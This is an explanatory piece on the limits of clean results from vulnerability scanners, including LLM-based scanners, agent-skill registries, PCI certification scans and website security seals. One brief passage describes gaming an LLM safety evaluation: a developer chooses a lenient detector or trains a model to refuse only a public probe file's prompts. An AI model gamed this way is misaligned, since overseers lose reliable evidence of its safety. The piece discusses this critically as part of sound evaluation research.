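Most published accuracy figures for software scanners come from small benchmarks rather than large collections of real flaws. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 static analyzers from the research literature and found that their evaluations relied on small benchmarks, usually made for that evaluation. LLM scanners may have a similar problem when developers test a detector only on machine-written examples, because real replies can be much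 messier.

### A planted website

A web scanner can also miss a flaw by failing to find the page that contains it. Adam Doupé, Marco Cova and Giovanni Vigna tested this in 2010 by running eleven commercial and open-source scanners on WackoPicko, a realistic photo-sharing site into which they had built 16 vulnerabilities. Eight of the vulnerabilities were not found by any scanner.

The scanners' automatic browsing could not reach some of those flaws, for instance because they appeared only after several steps in the right order. Finding others required an understanding of what the site was for. For example, a shopper could apply the same coupon repeatedly until the price reached zero, and every request would look normal. The researchers concluded that exploring a site was as hard and as important as recognising a flaw. The scanners are old and their numbers should not be applied to current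 products, but a clean scan is still no evidence about pages that the scanner never reached.

### Scanners built on language models

Newer scanners use language models to read code. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python web applications with 676 hand-labelled vulnerabilities. A detection counted only if the scanner named an acceptable weakness type within ten lines of the flaw.

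Three conventional tools found between 6.5% and 17.5% of the vulnerabilities, while ten general-purpose language models found between 20% and 50%. Each model received the same prompt and could search and read the files freely. The models did especially well on flaws that depend on the meaning of the code. They found 95% of the SQL injection flaws, in which user input ends up as part of a database command, compared with 32% for the conventional tools.

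A product from Pellew and Raza's own company, Kolega.Dev, had the highest recall, at 81%, but 61% of its alerts were false alarms. Another specialised system, from GitHub's security lab, had a recall of only 7.7%, because it picks three to five kinds of threat for each program and ignores the rest. Even if that system reported no flaws, most types of flaw would remain unexamined.

Pellew and Raza published their labels and raw results, so others can check for bias towards their own product. The choice of applications is a bigger concern. All 26 are public projects with deliberate flaws, made for teaching or for hacking contests, and the language models had probably seen some of them in training. They are also tiny, with about 20,000 lines in total. For these reasons, the models probably did better than they would on a company's private code. However, the tests used models from March 2026,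 and stronger ones have come out since.

Some models also failed to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 returned results for only 19 of the 26 applications, and the main scoring counts every flaw in the other seven as missed. That seems right for anyone relying on the scanner, because a run that breaks down leaves the same flaws in place as a run that finds nothing.

Even a weak tool would rarely return a clean result on code with this many vulnerabilities. The applications have about 26 each, and Semgrep's recall is 17.5%. If it detected each vulnerability independently, the chance of missing all of them in an application would be below 1%. The real chance is somewhat higher, because a tool that misses one flaw tends to miss others like it.

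### The same alerts before and after the fix

A clean result also loses value if the tool raises false alarms. Li and colleagues estimated how often this happens by scanning the patched version of each program. SpotBugs detected 17 flaws and still raised the same alert for 16 of them after the developers had fixed the code. Horusec detected 21 and did so for 6.

Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) made this check the main measurement of a much larger study, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*. They collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects, spread evenly over 2016 to 2025. Half came from before a vulnerability was fixed and half from after. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one version of Semgrep, and counted a snapshot as flagged if the tool raised a relevant alert anywhere in the files that the fix changed.

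The table below shows four of the seven results. The last column is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged snapshots that were vulnerable, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 50.1% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 50.1% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% | 48.5% |
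| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 50.6% |

Half of the snapshots were vulnerable. After a clean result from CodeQL or Semgrep, the probability of a vulnerability was still 50%, and a clean result from the best Infer release lowered it by little more than one percentage point. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled between 2021 and 2026, but its false alarms rose just as fast.

For example, one release of CodeQL warned about a possible arithmetic overflow in a file from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. The file had a known vulnerability, so the warning counted as a find. But the vulnerability involved an empty field in a web request. The fix didn't change the arithmetic, and CodeQL gave the same warning on the repaired code.

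This is a hard test, and it probably understates what the tools can do. Code just before a fix is almost identical to code just after it, so a tool that is good at spotting risky files would flag both versions, and the test would give it no credit. The repaired files may also have other, undiscovered flaws, in which case some alerts on them would be correct. Tang and colleagues did not compare vulnerable files with ordinary ones, and a clean result might be more informative in that comparison. Their results are still a strong reason to doubt that the lack of an alert is much evidence that any particular flaw is absent.

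Tang and colleagues also found many runs that had only partly worked. Semgrep reported success on all 20,000 snapshots, but in 79% of the cases they scored, its log showed code it could not fully parse or rules that timed out. In 109 cases it had scanned no files, and the absence of alerts counted as a clean result. Infer likewise reported success on a snapshot of the emulator QEMU after analysing zero source files. A garak line that reads 0 out of 0 can mislead in the same way. Tang and colleagues advise users to check the logs for such problems before trusting a result with no alerts.

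The study's original purpose was to test whether analyzers perform worse as code changes over time. With the mix of projects held constant, the 2024 release of CodeQL scored lower on later code than on earlier code, whether the gap was one year or nine. Two releases of Infer scored higher on later code, so there is no general rate at which scanners go out of date.

### The vulnerabilities that a benchmark leaves out

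A benchmark of known vulnerabilities can't include those that nobody has found. If they have stayed hidden because they are subtle, scanners probably miss a larger share of them than of the known ones, so the measured miss rate is too low.

Experiments that use CVEs also underestimate scanners, because flaws that developers find with a scanner and fix before release never get a CVE number. Suppose programmers write 100 vulnerabilities and a scanner can catch 50 of them. If half of the projects use the scanner and fix everything it finds, 25 vulnerabilities disappear before release. The scanner can catch 25 of the remaining 75, so a later experiment would measure its recall as 33% instead of 50%. The effect could be large, because static analyzers are common. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey by Moritz Beller and colleagues in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one.

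The two gaps push the measured miss rate in opposite directions, and none of these experiments can show which is larger.

The low figure may also be the right one for some users. Suppose a team scans code with 100 vulnerabilities, fixes the 50 that the scanner reports, and scans again. The second scan is clean, but 50 vulnerabilities remain. The scanner can't detect any of them, so its recall on the remaining vulnerabilities is zero. This clean result confirms that the team dealt with the alerts, but it doesn't show whether the code has other flaws.

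Practical limits also affect which programs a benchmark includes. Li and colleagues began with 680 programs and kept the 165 that they could still build. Of the 165 vulnerabilities in those programs, 38 came from jackson-databind, a popular library, and no tool found any of them. Without that library, the combined miss rate would fall from 70.9% to 62%.

### One tool, many miss rates

A miss rate is an average over the flaws in a particular benchmark. A tool that misses 20% of one type of flaw and 90% of another has a miss rate of 55% on a benchmark where the two types are equally common, and 83% on one where nine flaws in ten are of the second type.

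Published figures for the same tool vary. *QLCoder* (2025) and *QLPro* (2025) both introduced systems that use language models to improve on CodeQL, and measured CodeQL for comparison.

| Test | CodeQL's recall | Semgrep's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, right method and right type | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Li and colleagues, any alert in a vulnerable file | 14.5% | 36.4% |
| Pellew and Raza | not tested | 17.5% |
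| *QLCoder*, 130 vulnerabilities | 20.0% | not compared here |
| Tang and colleagues, CodeQL's 2026 release | 20.7% | 46.5% |
| *QLPro* | 38.7% | not compared here |

The rows differ in programming language, types of flaw, tool version and settings, and matching rule, so it's impossible to tell how much each difference affected the results. Even the same tool's results can vary between collections of bugs. In the Java quality study, SpotBugs caught 19.4% of the bugs in one collection and none in another.

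So neither 47% nor any other figure here should be taken as the miss rate of static analyzers in general. A user who wants a number for Bayes' rule would do better with one from a test on similar code, with similar flaws and the same settings, though even that would be a rough estimate. The figures don't apply to an LLM scanner at all, because it judges replies instead of reading code.

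## Comparisons: how often scanners disagree about the same target

Measuring a scanner's miss rate requires a list of the target's known flaws, which most targets don't have, but comparing several scanners on the same target does not. If two scanners test for the same thing and one flags the target while the other passes it, at least one of them is wrong.

Agreement between two scanners is less informative than disagreement, because they also agree when both are wrong. For yes-or-no verdicts, the two error rates add up to the rate of disagreement plus twice the share of targets on which both scanners are wrong. A comparison measures only the disagreement. If two scanners disagree on 10% of targets, their error rates add up to at least 10%, but the total could be much higher if both are often wrong about the same targets.

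### Three scanners on 61,990 agent skills

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that went viral in early 2026. Its users share "skills", which are mostly text files that tell the agent how to carry out a task. The task may involve running commands, going online or using passwords. ClawHub, the public registry for these skills, had 65,175 listings in June, most of them with verdicts from three scanners. One uses a language model, one is a static analyzer, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many outside malware engines.

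*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares three scanners' verdicts on the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a usable answer. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. In 15,874 of these disagreements, only the language-model scanner flagged the skill. If every skill has a single right answer, each disagreement includes at least one wrong verdict, so at least 12.7% of the 185,970 verdicts were wrong.

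That condition is doubtful, because the scanners inspect different features under different rules. Nearly all the flags were also mild. The language-model scanner called 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious, and scanners can easily set different thresholds for "suspicious". *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues, 2021) is a clearer example of this problem. It found little to no agreement among six tools on 47 Java projects, but one of the tools mainly checks whether code follows a style guide, while another looks for defects such as memory leaks. Low agreement between tools with such different purposes doesn't show that either works badly.

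To find out which verdicts were right, Xiong and Zhang sampled 180 of the 276 skills whose exact files they could recover from an archive. Two reviewers read each skill without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then settled their differences by discussion. They flagged 69 of the 180 for raising a definite concern that a person ought to look at, which is a much lower bar than malice.

The results in the table are weighted to represent all 276 skills. The last column is the false omission rate, the share of passed skills that the reviewers flagged. Xiong and Zhang published the 24% in the bottom row, and the remaining values in that row and in the last column can be calculated from their other figures.

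| Scanner | Recall | Specificity | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 23% |
| Static analyzer | 22% | 95% | 34% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 36% |
| All three, counting a flag from any | 65% | 69% | 24% |

The reviewers found a concern in about 39% of the skills in this pool. Among skills that the language-model scanner passed, the share was 23%, and among those that the other two scanners also passed, it was 24%. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but the two extra clean results clearly did not help much, because the extra flags from those scanners were mostly false alarms. When the language-model scanner passed a skill and another scanner flagged it, the reviewers agreed with the flag only about 18% of the time, a rough figure based on about 25 skills.

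Judged against the human labels, about a third of the three scanners' verdicts in this pool were wrong, but contradictions between the scanners would have proved errors in no more than 15% of the verdicts.

The pool contained only skills that had not changed since March, so it was not a random sample of the registry, and another pair of reviewers might have used a different threshold. For these reasons, the 24% should not be applied to the 37,842 skills on ClawHub that all three scanners passed. But it is evidence against registries trusting a skill once every scanner has passed it. Xiong and Zhang likewise conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote can be treated as ground truth.

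### Scanners that look up known flaws

Judging a skill takes some interpretation, so some disagreement is to be expected. Dependency scanners seem to have a much easier job. They list the outside packages a program uses, called its dependencies, and look up each version in a database of known vulnerabilities.

Imtiaz, Thorn and Williams (2021), in *A comparative study of vulnerability reporting by software composition analysis tools*, ran nine such scanners on OpenMRS, a large web application for medical records. In the Java part, the number of vulnerable dependencies that a scanner reported ranged from 17 to 332. In the JavaScript part it ranged from 32 to 239. (The paper is inconsistent about the lowest Java figure, and one of its tables implies 20.)

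Some of this gap comes from how the scanners count. The scanner that reported 332 had included 200 of OpenMRS's own modules, which had 20 distinct vulnerabilities among them. In one JavaScript package, it listed 31 functions as separate dependencies and repeated the same seven vulnerabilities for each.

Other differences would matter to someone with a clean report. OpenMRS used version 1.7.0 of the package commons-beanutils. Three scanners reported two vulnerabilities in it, two reported one each (and not the same one), and the scanner Snyk reported none. Snyk's database listed both flaws, but one as starting with version 1.8.0 and the other with version 1.9.2. The US government's database listed every version up to 1.9.1 for the first flaw and up to 1.9.3 for the second. Imtiaz and colleagues don't say which database was right. A user who saw only Snyk's result would not have known that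 the databases differed.

Results also differed within one of the nine scanners, Eclipse Steady, which uses two methods to try to determine whether an application uses the vulnerable part of a package. One traces possible calls through the source code, and the other records which code runs during the developers' tests. Of 2,489 alerts, call tracing linked 54 to vulnerable code that the application could reach, and the tests ran vulnerable code for 41. Only 13 alerts were in both groups. In 11 cases, the tests ran the vulnerable code although call tracing had found no use of the affected package.

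For those 11, the tests ran the vulnerable function, so the method that reported it as unused was wrong. A pass cannot settle a disagreement this way. The tests covered only about 20% of the code, so when they did not run a vulnerable function, that is weak evidence that the function is unused.

Scanners also disagree about container images. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025), in *Vexed by VEX Tools*, ran seven scanners on 48 images. All seven can report in VEX, a format for stating whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. Their totals ranged from 191 findings to 18,680.

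The two most similar scanners, Trivy and Grype, shared 69% of their combined findings. Some pairs shared none, and no finding appeared in all seven reports. Changing the input could matter almost as much as changing the scanner. When Trivy scanned an image directly and then scanned a list of components it had made from the same image, the two sets of results overlapped by only 55%.

Docker Hub, the site that distributes the images, listed eight of them as having no vulnerabilities, but every scanner found some. The totals for the eight images ranged from one to about 1,300, and Docker's own scanner found 14. Many of these findings disappear if the user counts only vulnerabilities with the status "affected", meaning active and unpatched. With this filter, the results of the same run of another scanner, DepScan, fall from 338 findings to zero. Snyk also reports zero, while Grype still reports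 112.

Some of the disagreement arises because databases give the same flaw different identifiers. One flaw in a Python library has three identifiers in three databases, and a simple comparison counts it as three flaws. But when Churakova and colleagues repeated the comparison using only CVE numbers, the overlap between Trivy and Grype rose to just 76%.

The best predictor of agreement was whether two scanners consulted the same databases. Across pairs of scanners, overlap in databases had a correlation of 0.88 with overlap in findings (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). A second clean report therefore adds little evidence if it comes from a scanner that uses the same database as the first. Both scanners will miss a flaw if the database lacks an entry for it or gives the wrong version range. Churakova and colleagues recommend combining scanners whose results overlap little, which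 makes sense for finding more flaws. But low overlap can also mean that one of the scanners is poor, and the researchers did not check which findings were correct.

### Different versions of one scanner

Updating a scanner also changes its results, sometimes for the worse. Jean-Charles Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 CVEs from open-source projects. Tang and colleagues cite their finding that 21 vulnerabilities detected by one version went undetected after a version change. Later versions never detected 17 of them again. All the versions together detected 171 of the CVEs, so CodeQL lost about one in eight of its detections after a version change.

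Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) saw little improvement in accuracy over time in *An In-Depth Analysis of the CodeQL Ecosystem*, a smaller study of ten CodeQL versions and seven programming languages. They credited CodeQL with a detection only if its alert had a similar weakness type, was near the lines the fix changed, and disappeared after the fix. The detection rate stayed at 1% or 2% for C and C++, while for Java it moved between 0% and 20% with no steady direction. Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel don't explain the zeros, and some runs may have failed.

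Infer also performed worse after an update. Its 2024 release was the only one of the seven set-ups in Tang and colleagues' experiment that flagged clearly more vulnerable snapshots than fixed ones. The 2026 release flagged 8.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 8.9% of the fixed ones, so a clean result from it was no evidence in that test that a snapshot had been fixed. Updates also changed which code a scanner could process. For 458 snapshots, only one of CodeQL's 2021 and 2024 releases completed the analysis.

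These comparisons mix several causes, because a new release can change the rules and how the scanner reads code, as well as the engine. For a user, which of these caused a difference matters less than when it appeared. If alerts disappear just after an update, the developers may have fixed the problem or the scanner may have stopped detecting it. Running both scanner versions on the same code separates the two explanations, because the scanner is then the only thing that could make an alert disappear.

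### Estimating what every tool missed

Biologists have long estimated how many animals they have not seen by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting how many in a later catch have marks. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers brought this "capture-recapture" method to software in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after several people had inspected the same document. The findings of two scanners can serve as the two catches.

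Suppose tool A finds 20 flaws and tool B finds 15, and 5 of these are the same. A found 5 of B's 15 flaws, or one third. If B's finds are a fair sample of all the flaws, A found about a third of all of them, so there are about 60. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* gives the formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

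20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two tools found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so an estimated 30 remain unseen.

The estimated recall from the same numbers is 33% for tool A and 25% for tool B. Once the developers fix the 30 known flaws, both tools will give a clean result even though an estimated 30 flaws remain.

The estimate is fragile because the tools shared only five flaws. It would have been 75 if they had shared four, and 50 if they had shared six.

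A more serious problem is that B's finds are usually not a fair sample. B tends to find the flaws that are easy for every tool, so A's success on them makes A look better than it is. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard, and each tool finds 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each tool finds 20 flaws on average, and about 13 of these are in both reports. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31 flaws. The tools have found 27 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that about 4 are left, when there are actually 73.

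Other mistakes push the estimate up. False alarms add to each tool's count, but the tools rarely share them, so the overlap looks too small. If 10 of A's 20 findings and 5 of B's 15 were false, and the tools shared none of the false ones, the corrected estimate would be 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 flaws, with only five unseen. The estimate also rises when the tools give the same flaw different names or specialise in different kinds of flaw. The findings need checking and matching before the formula is applied, and even then the result is a rough guide.

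Tests on real inspections suggest that easy flaws usually have the larger effect. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method on inspection data and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. This result may not carry over from human inspectors to scanners, but if it does, it affects most users, who rarely have four different scanners.

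*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a comparison in which Echo had three AI models hunt for vulnerabilities in the same three open-source projects. Echo is a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, and *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security) describes it as a software supply chain company. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by only one.

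This may be evidence that different models find different weaknesses, as Echo claims, but chance would produce almost the same pattern even if the models were all good at finding the same things. Suppose each model has the same chance of finding any given issue, whatever the others find. The ratio of 20 issues found by two models to 100 found by only one then implies a chance of one in six. At that rate, the projects would have about 288 issues in all, and the expected number found by all three models would be 1.3, close to the one that Echo reports.

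Running the same model twice would help tell the two explanations apart, because two runs of one model might overlap just as little. Mitchell reports no such test. Under either explanation, a clean result from one of these models would be weak evidence. The calculation implies that all three models missed about 167 issues, and the real number is higher if some issues are hard for every model.

Capture-recapture can't produce an estimate when both tools find nothing, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A user with two clean results needs figures from earlier runs that found flaws.

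### What a second clean result adds

The value of a second clean result depends on how many of the first scanner's misses the second scanner would catch. Its overall recall can be misleading, since most of the flaws it catches may be ones the first scanner also catches.

By Bayes' rule, one clean result from a scanner that misses 47% of flaws lowers a 50% probability of a flaw to 32%. If a second scanner has the same miss rate but its misses are unrelated to the first's, both will miss the flaw 22% of the time, and two clean results lower the probability to 18%. If the second scanner catches only a fifth of what the first one misses, the probability falls to 27%. If it misses exactly the same flaws, the probability stays at 32%, no matter how many such scanners the user adds.

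Real sets of scanners fall in between. Lipp and colleagues' best set of five analyzers missed 30% of flaws, so five clean results would lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 23%. The last four results together lower it less than the first does. The worst case also occurs, as when all seven of Li and colleagues' tools missed every flaw in jackson-databind. For those flaws, seven clean results would have been no better evidence than one.

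Two clean reports are not enough to measure this dependence. It is probably substantial among LLM scanners that use the same published jailbreak prompts or similar detectors, though detectors can also disagree about the same replies.

Different kinds of scanners are less likely to miss the same vulnerabilities. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of testing OpenMRS, a medical records system: static analyzers, automated tools that attack the running application, people following written test cases, and people exploring the system freely. Each approach found vulnerabilities that the other three missed. The static analyzers found the most, but the people who explored freely found more of the severe ones, and the manual methods did at least as well as the automated tools per hour of work. The study covered only one application,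 but it repeated earlier work by Austin and colleagues on three other medical records systems, where no single method had been enough either.

Such a thorough comparison takes a lot of work. To collect the data, Elder and colleagues needed four graduate students, who together worked eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, as well as an undergraduate and a large security class.

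## Field studies: websites and merchants certified by a passing scan

Few website owners could afford a comparison as thorough as the one on OpenMRS. Owners who want to show customers that a site is safe usually buy a single automated scan. Security companies have long issued public certificates to sites that pass, much as ClawHub now shows scanners' verdicts next to agent skills. Researchers have tested these certificates by attacking certified sites, with permission, and by submitting deliberately flawed online shops for certification.

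### Websites with a security seal

A security seal is a small image, often with a padlock or a security company's logo, that a website displays after passing the company's scan. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten companies that sold seals for $84 to $2,388 a year. They found 8,302 websites that used the seals, more than a third of which were shops.

The scans usually run daily or weekly. If a scan finds a flaw, the site's owner typically has a few days to fix it before the seal disappears. Shoppers therefore can't tell a site that has lost its seal from one that never bought one. Three of the ten companies left the seal visible even after a scan found vulnerabilities, although for two of them the page behind the seal no longer showed a pass.

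To test whether sites with seals followed better security practices, the researchers paired 2,238 of them with sites that had no seal but were in the same category and within ten places in a popularity ranking. A program visited up to eleven pages on each site and checked for nine signs of good or bad practice that are visible without an attack. Only three of the nine differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain. Sites with seals more often hid their cookies from scripts, which makes logins harder to steal (42% against 30%). Sites without seals more often protected their forms against forged submissions (11.9% against 6.4%) and stopped other sites from embedding their pages (5.1% against 3.7%).

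These are signs of general care rather than flaws, and a scan could remove flaws from a site without changing any of them. For more direct evidence, the researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand. Nine agreed. With one working day per site, the researchers found severe flaws in seven of them. In three of the four shops they analysed, they could order goods at prices they chose themselves, which an automated scanner would struggle to recognise as wrong. But six of the nine sites also had simple flaws that a scanner should catch. (One certified shop returned a database error when the researchers wrote to ask for permission, because their message contained the apostrophe in "don't".)

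With only nine sites, the 95% interval for the share with severe flaws runs from 40% to 97%, and owners who agree to an attack may be unusual. The result shows that a site can easily have both a seal and a severe flaw. It can't show whether sites with seals had fewer flaws than others, because the researchers did not attack any sites without seals.

### A shop with twelve flaws

Van Goethem and colleagues also built a web shop with twelve known flaws and obtained scans from eight of the companies. The best scan found five of the eleven flaws it claimed to look for. Five others found three or four each, and two found none. The shop's server logs showed that those two were only general network scans, which are not designed to find flaws in web applications. They would have given almost any shop built this way a clean result.

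Only four of the eight companies caught a textbook SQL injection flaw. Together, the companies found eight of the twelve flaws, so a shop with every seal could still have had the other four.

Three ordinary web scanners found five, five and six of eleven flaws in the same shop, at least as many as the best seal company found. This may be partly because seal companies set their scanners to avoid false alarms and so miss more flaws, as Van Goethem and colleagues suggest. A professional tester can discard a false alarm, but a shop owner who loses a seal because of one will complain or cancel.

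### The payment-card rule

Merchants who take card payments have a stronger reason to pass a scan, because their banks can require it. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set up a council to write security rules for everyone who handles card data. A merchant subject to the council's scanning rule must pass an external scan by an approved vendor at least every three months.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans* defines a "clean" or "passing" external scan as one that finds no automatic failures, such as a default password, and no vulnerability that scores 4.0 or higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The automatic failures listed in Tenable's *PCI DSS compliance* include SQL injection and cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in other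 visitors' browsers. After a failed scan, the merchant fixes the problems and scans again until the result is clean.

The PCI Security Standards Council does not present a passing scan as proof of security. Its *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and a manual penetration test to trying to pick the lock. *A Risk Based Approach to Vulnerability Management in PCI DSS*, also from the council, adds that scanning without a login misses many vulnerabilities.

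A clean result can also be out of date long before the next quarterly scan. According to figures from the security company Qualys in the council's 2024 guide, attackers exploited a quarter of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure in 2023, and another half within 19 days. The council recommends scanning more often than quarterly.

### Six scanners certify a flawed shop

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested how well this system worked. They built a shop with 35 flaws, of which a scanner could detect 29 from outside. The rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29. They then bought or tried six commercial scanning services, four of them approved by the council. After each scan they fixed only what the service demanded, then rescanned until the service certified the shop.

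All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's system, so the two share a row.

| Service | Approved | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification | Detected but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
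| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

The rules required merchants to fix all seven flaws that remained after Scanner 2's certification. Two of them were SQL injection flaws in the login pages, each with a severity score of 9.8. Scanner 2 also falsely reported an SQL injection flaw because of the shop's currency menu. The researchers had to change this harmless code to get the certificate, which they received with both real SQL injection flaws still in place.

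### How a threshold becomes a target

A merchant can get a clean result more easily by hiding flaws from the scanner than by fixing them. Van Goethem and colleagues added two lines to their server's settings so that it sent the seal companies' scanners a plain static page instead of the flawed shop. This worked against every company they tested.

Vendors can also produce a clean result by rating a flaw as minor. All six payment-card services detected that the test shop's database was open to the internet, which should have failed the shop under the council's guidelines. Only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. The other four reported the problem as low-risk or as information only, and certified the shop.

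Vendors have a financial reason to be lenient, because merchants choose and pay them. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict vendor may lose customers who are tired of failing. Vendors also have less reason to detect vulnerabilities that score below the threshold of 4. A council member told the researchers that the test sites used to assess scanning vendors leave these vulnerabilities out, so a vendor can win approval without detecting any of them.

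Incentives probably don't explain all the misses. Each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, which suggests that they were trying to find flaws. When the researchers ran four general web scanners on seven of the flaws that every payment-card service had missed, the scanners together found only two, so these flaws seem to have been hard to detect from outside. Leniency better explains the flaws that a service detected and then let through.

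The PCI Security Standards Council tests each vendor's system before approval and requires re-approval every year, according to its *Approved Scanning Vendors*. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing its test sites to stop vendors from gaming them, and that it warns or removes vendors after complaints. All four approved services also made the researchers switch off TLS 1.0, an outdated encryption protocol, although its score of 3.7 was below the threshold.

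A developer who must get a language model's attack success rate below some limit has similar options. They can make the model safer, but they can also choose a lenient detector or train the model to refuse the exact prompts in a public probe file.

### Live merchants

Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They used only 17 gentle tests, to avoid disrupting the sites. They found that 1,031 of the sites (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification.

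The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from other companies' servers without checking that nobody had altered them. Only one of the six services had detected this flaw in the test shop. The researchers rated it as medium severity on live sites because an attacker would still need to prepare a malicious script. Their counts for all the flaws they rated high add up to 334, so at most 28% of the sites had a high-severity flaw.

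The researchers also had no records of which sites had passed a scan. They assumed that most had, because banks require proof of compliance. Some sites may never have needed a scan. According to the council's 2024 guide, the scanning rule did not cover merchants who send customers to an outside company's payment page until version 4 of the standard, which appeared after this study. The 86% is therefore a rate for merchants in general, and the rate among those with a passing scan could differ.

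### The ControlScan case

A certificate can also mislead when the scan behind it works properly. In February 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with ControlScan, a company that sold website seals. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) compared what shoppers saw with what ControlScan had done "in many instances".

| Seal | What shoppers saw | What ControlScan did, according to the FTC |
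|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | An assurance that their personal information was safe | Checked the business address, ownership and domain registration |
| Verified Secure | A padlock and the current date | Scanned the site once a week |
| Registered Member | A statement that the site was working towards the card industry's standards | Gave the seal to sites that had failed the scan, and did not require them to fix anything |
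| Privacy Protected | A statement that ControlScan had reviewed the site's privacy practices | Checked that the site had posted a privacy policy |
| Privacy Reviewed | A statement that ControlScan reviews members' privacy policies | Gave the seal to sites that had not posted one |

A site qualified for the Registered Member seal when a scan found an actual or potential severe vulnerability, and the owner could then display the seal indefinitely. All five seals showed the current date, although ControlScan scanned sites weekly at most and never rechecked the holders of some seals.

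ControlScan settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) banned the company from misrepresenting what it verified or how often, and required it to notify its customers. The order also imposed a $750,000 judgment, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay. The FTC's *Richard J. Stanton; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) describes a separate settlement in which the founder agreed to pay $102,000.

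Customers had to remove four of the seals but could keep Verified Secure, the one that required a passing scan. The FTC had objected to the date on that seal, and its complaint did not cover how many flaws the scans missed. The settlement let the seal remain once ControlScan stopped misrepresenting how often it checked, so the settlement is not evidence that the scans were good.

### What a weak certificate may still achieve

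Even a poor certificate can make a site safer. In the payment-card experiment, Scanner 5 cost $250 a year and reduced the shop's externally detectable flaws from 29 to 15, which is good value for a small merchant who would otherwise have done nothing. The $2,995 service left 18 flaws, so a higher price did not guarantee a stricter scan.

The live measurements also fit the idea that scans raise the minimum standard. Three of the test shop's flaws were gone by the time it received each certificate: a database with no password, folders that anyone could browse, and an old debugging feature, HTTP TRACE. The researchers found neither of the first two on any of the 1,203 live sites, and found the third on 4%. But 14% of the live sites allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, a flaw that none of the six services had caught in the shop. One would expect this pattern if merchants fix what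 scanners report. However, the first two flaws may be rare on professional sites anyway, and the gentle tests could have missed some cases.

Seals may also prompt repairs. Van Goethem and colleagues made daily visits to the 8,302 sites with seals for two months, and on 333 of them the seal disappeared or reappeared at least once. A returning seal suggests that the owner fixed a flaw. But an attacker who watches for seals to disappear can learn which sites probably have a known weakness.

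None of this shows how much safer a site becomes by buying a seal, because sites that buy one differ from those that don't, even when they are matched by category and popularity. Careful owners may buy a seal as one precaution among many, which would make seals look more effective than they are, while owners with something to hide may buy one to reassure customers, which would make seals look less effective. Van Goethem and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman of a related product, seals that vouch for a company's honesty and privacy policy. Sites with those seals were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without them.

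The studies also counted flaws and missing protections rather than break-ins. The retailer Target was certified as compliant when it lost data on 40 million cards in 2013, and Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices inside its own network, which an external scan can't detect. One case doesn't show whether certified merchants suffer fewer thefts on average.

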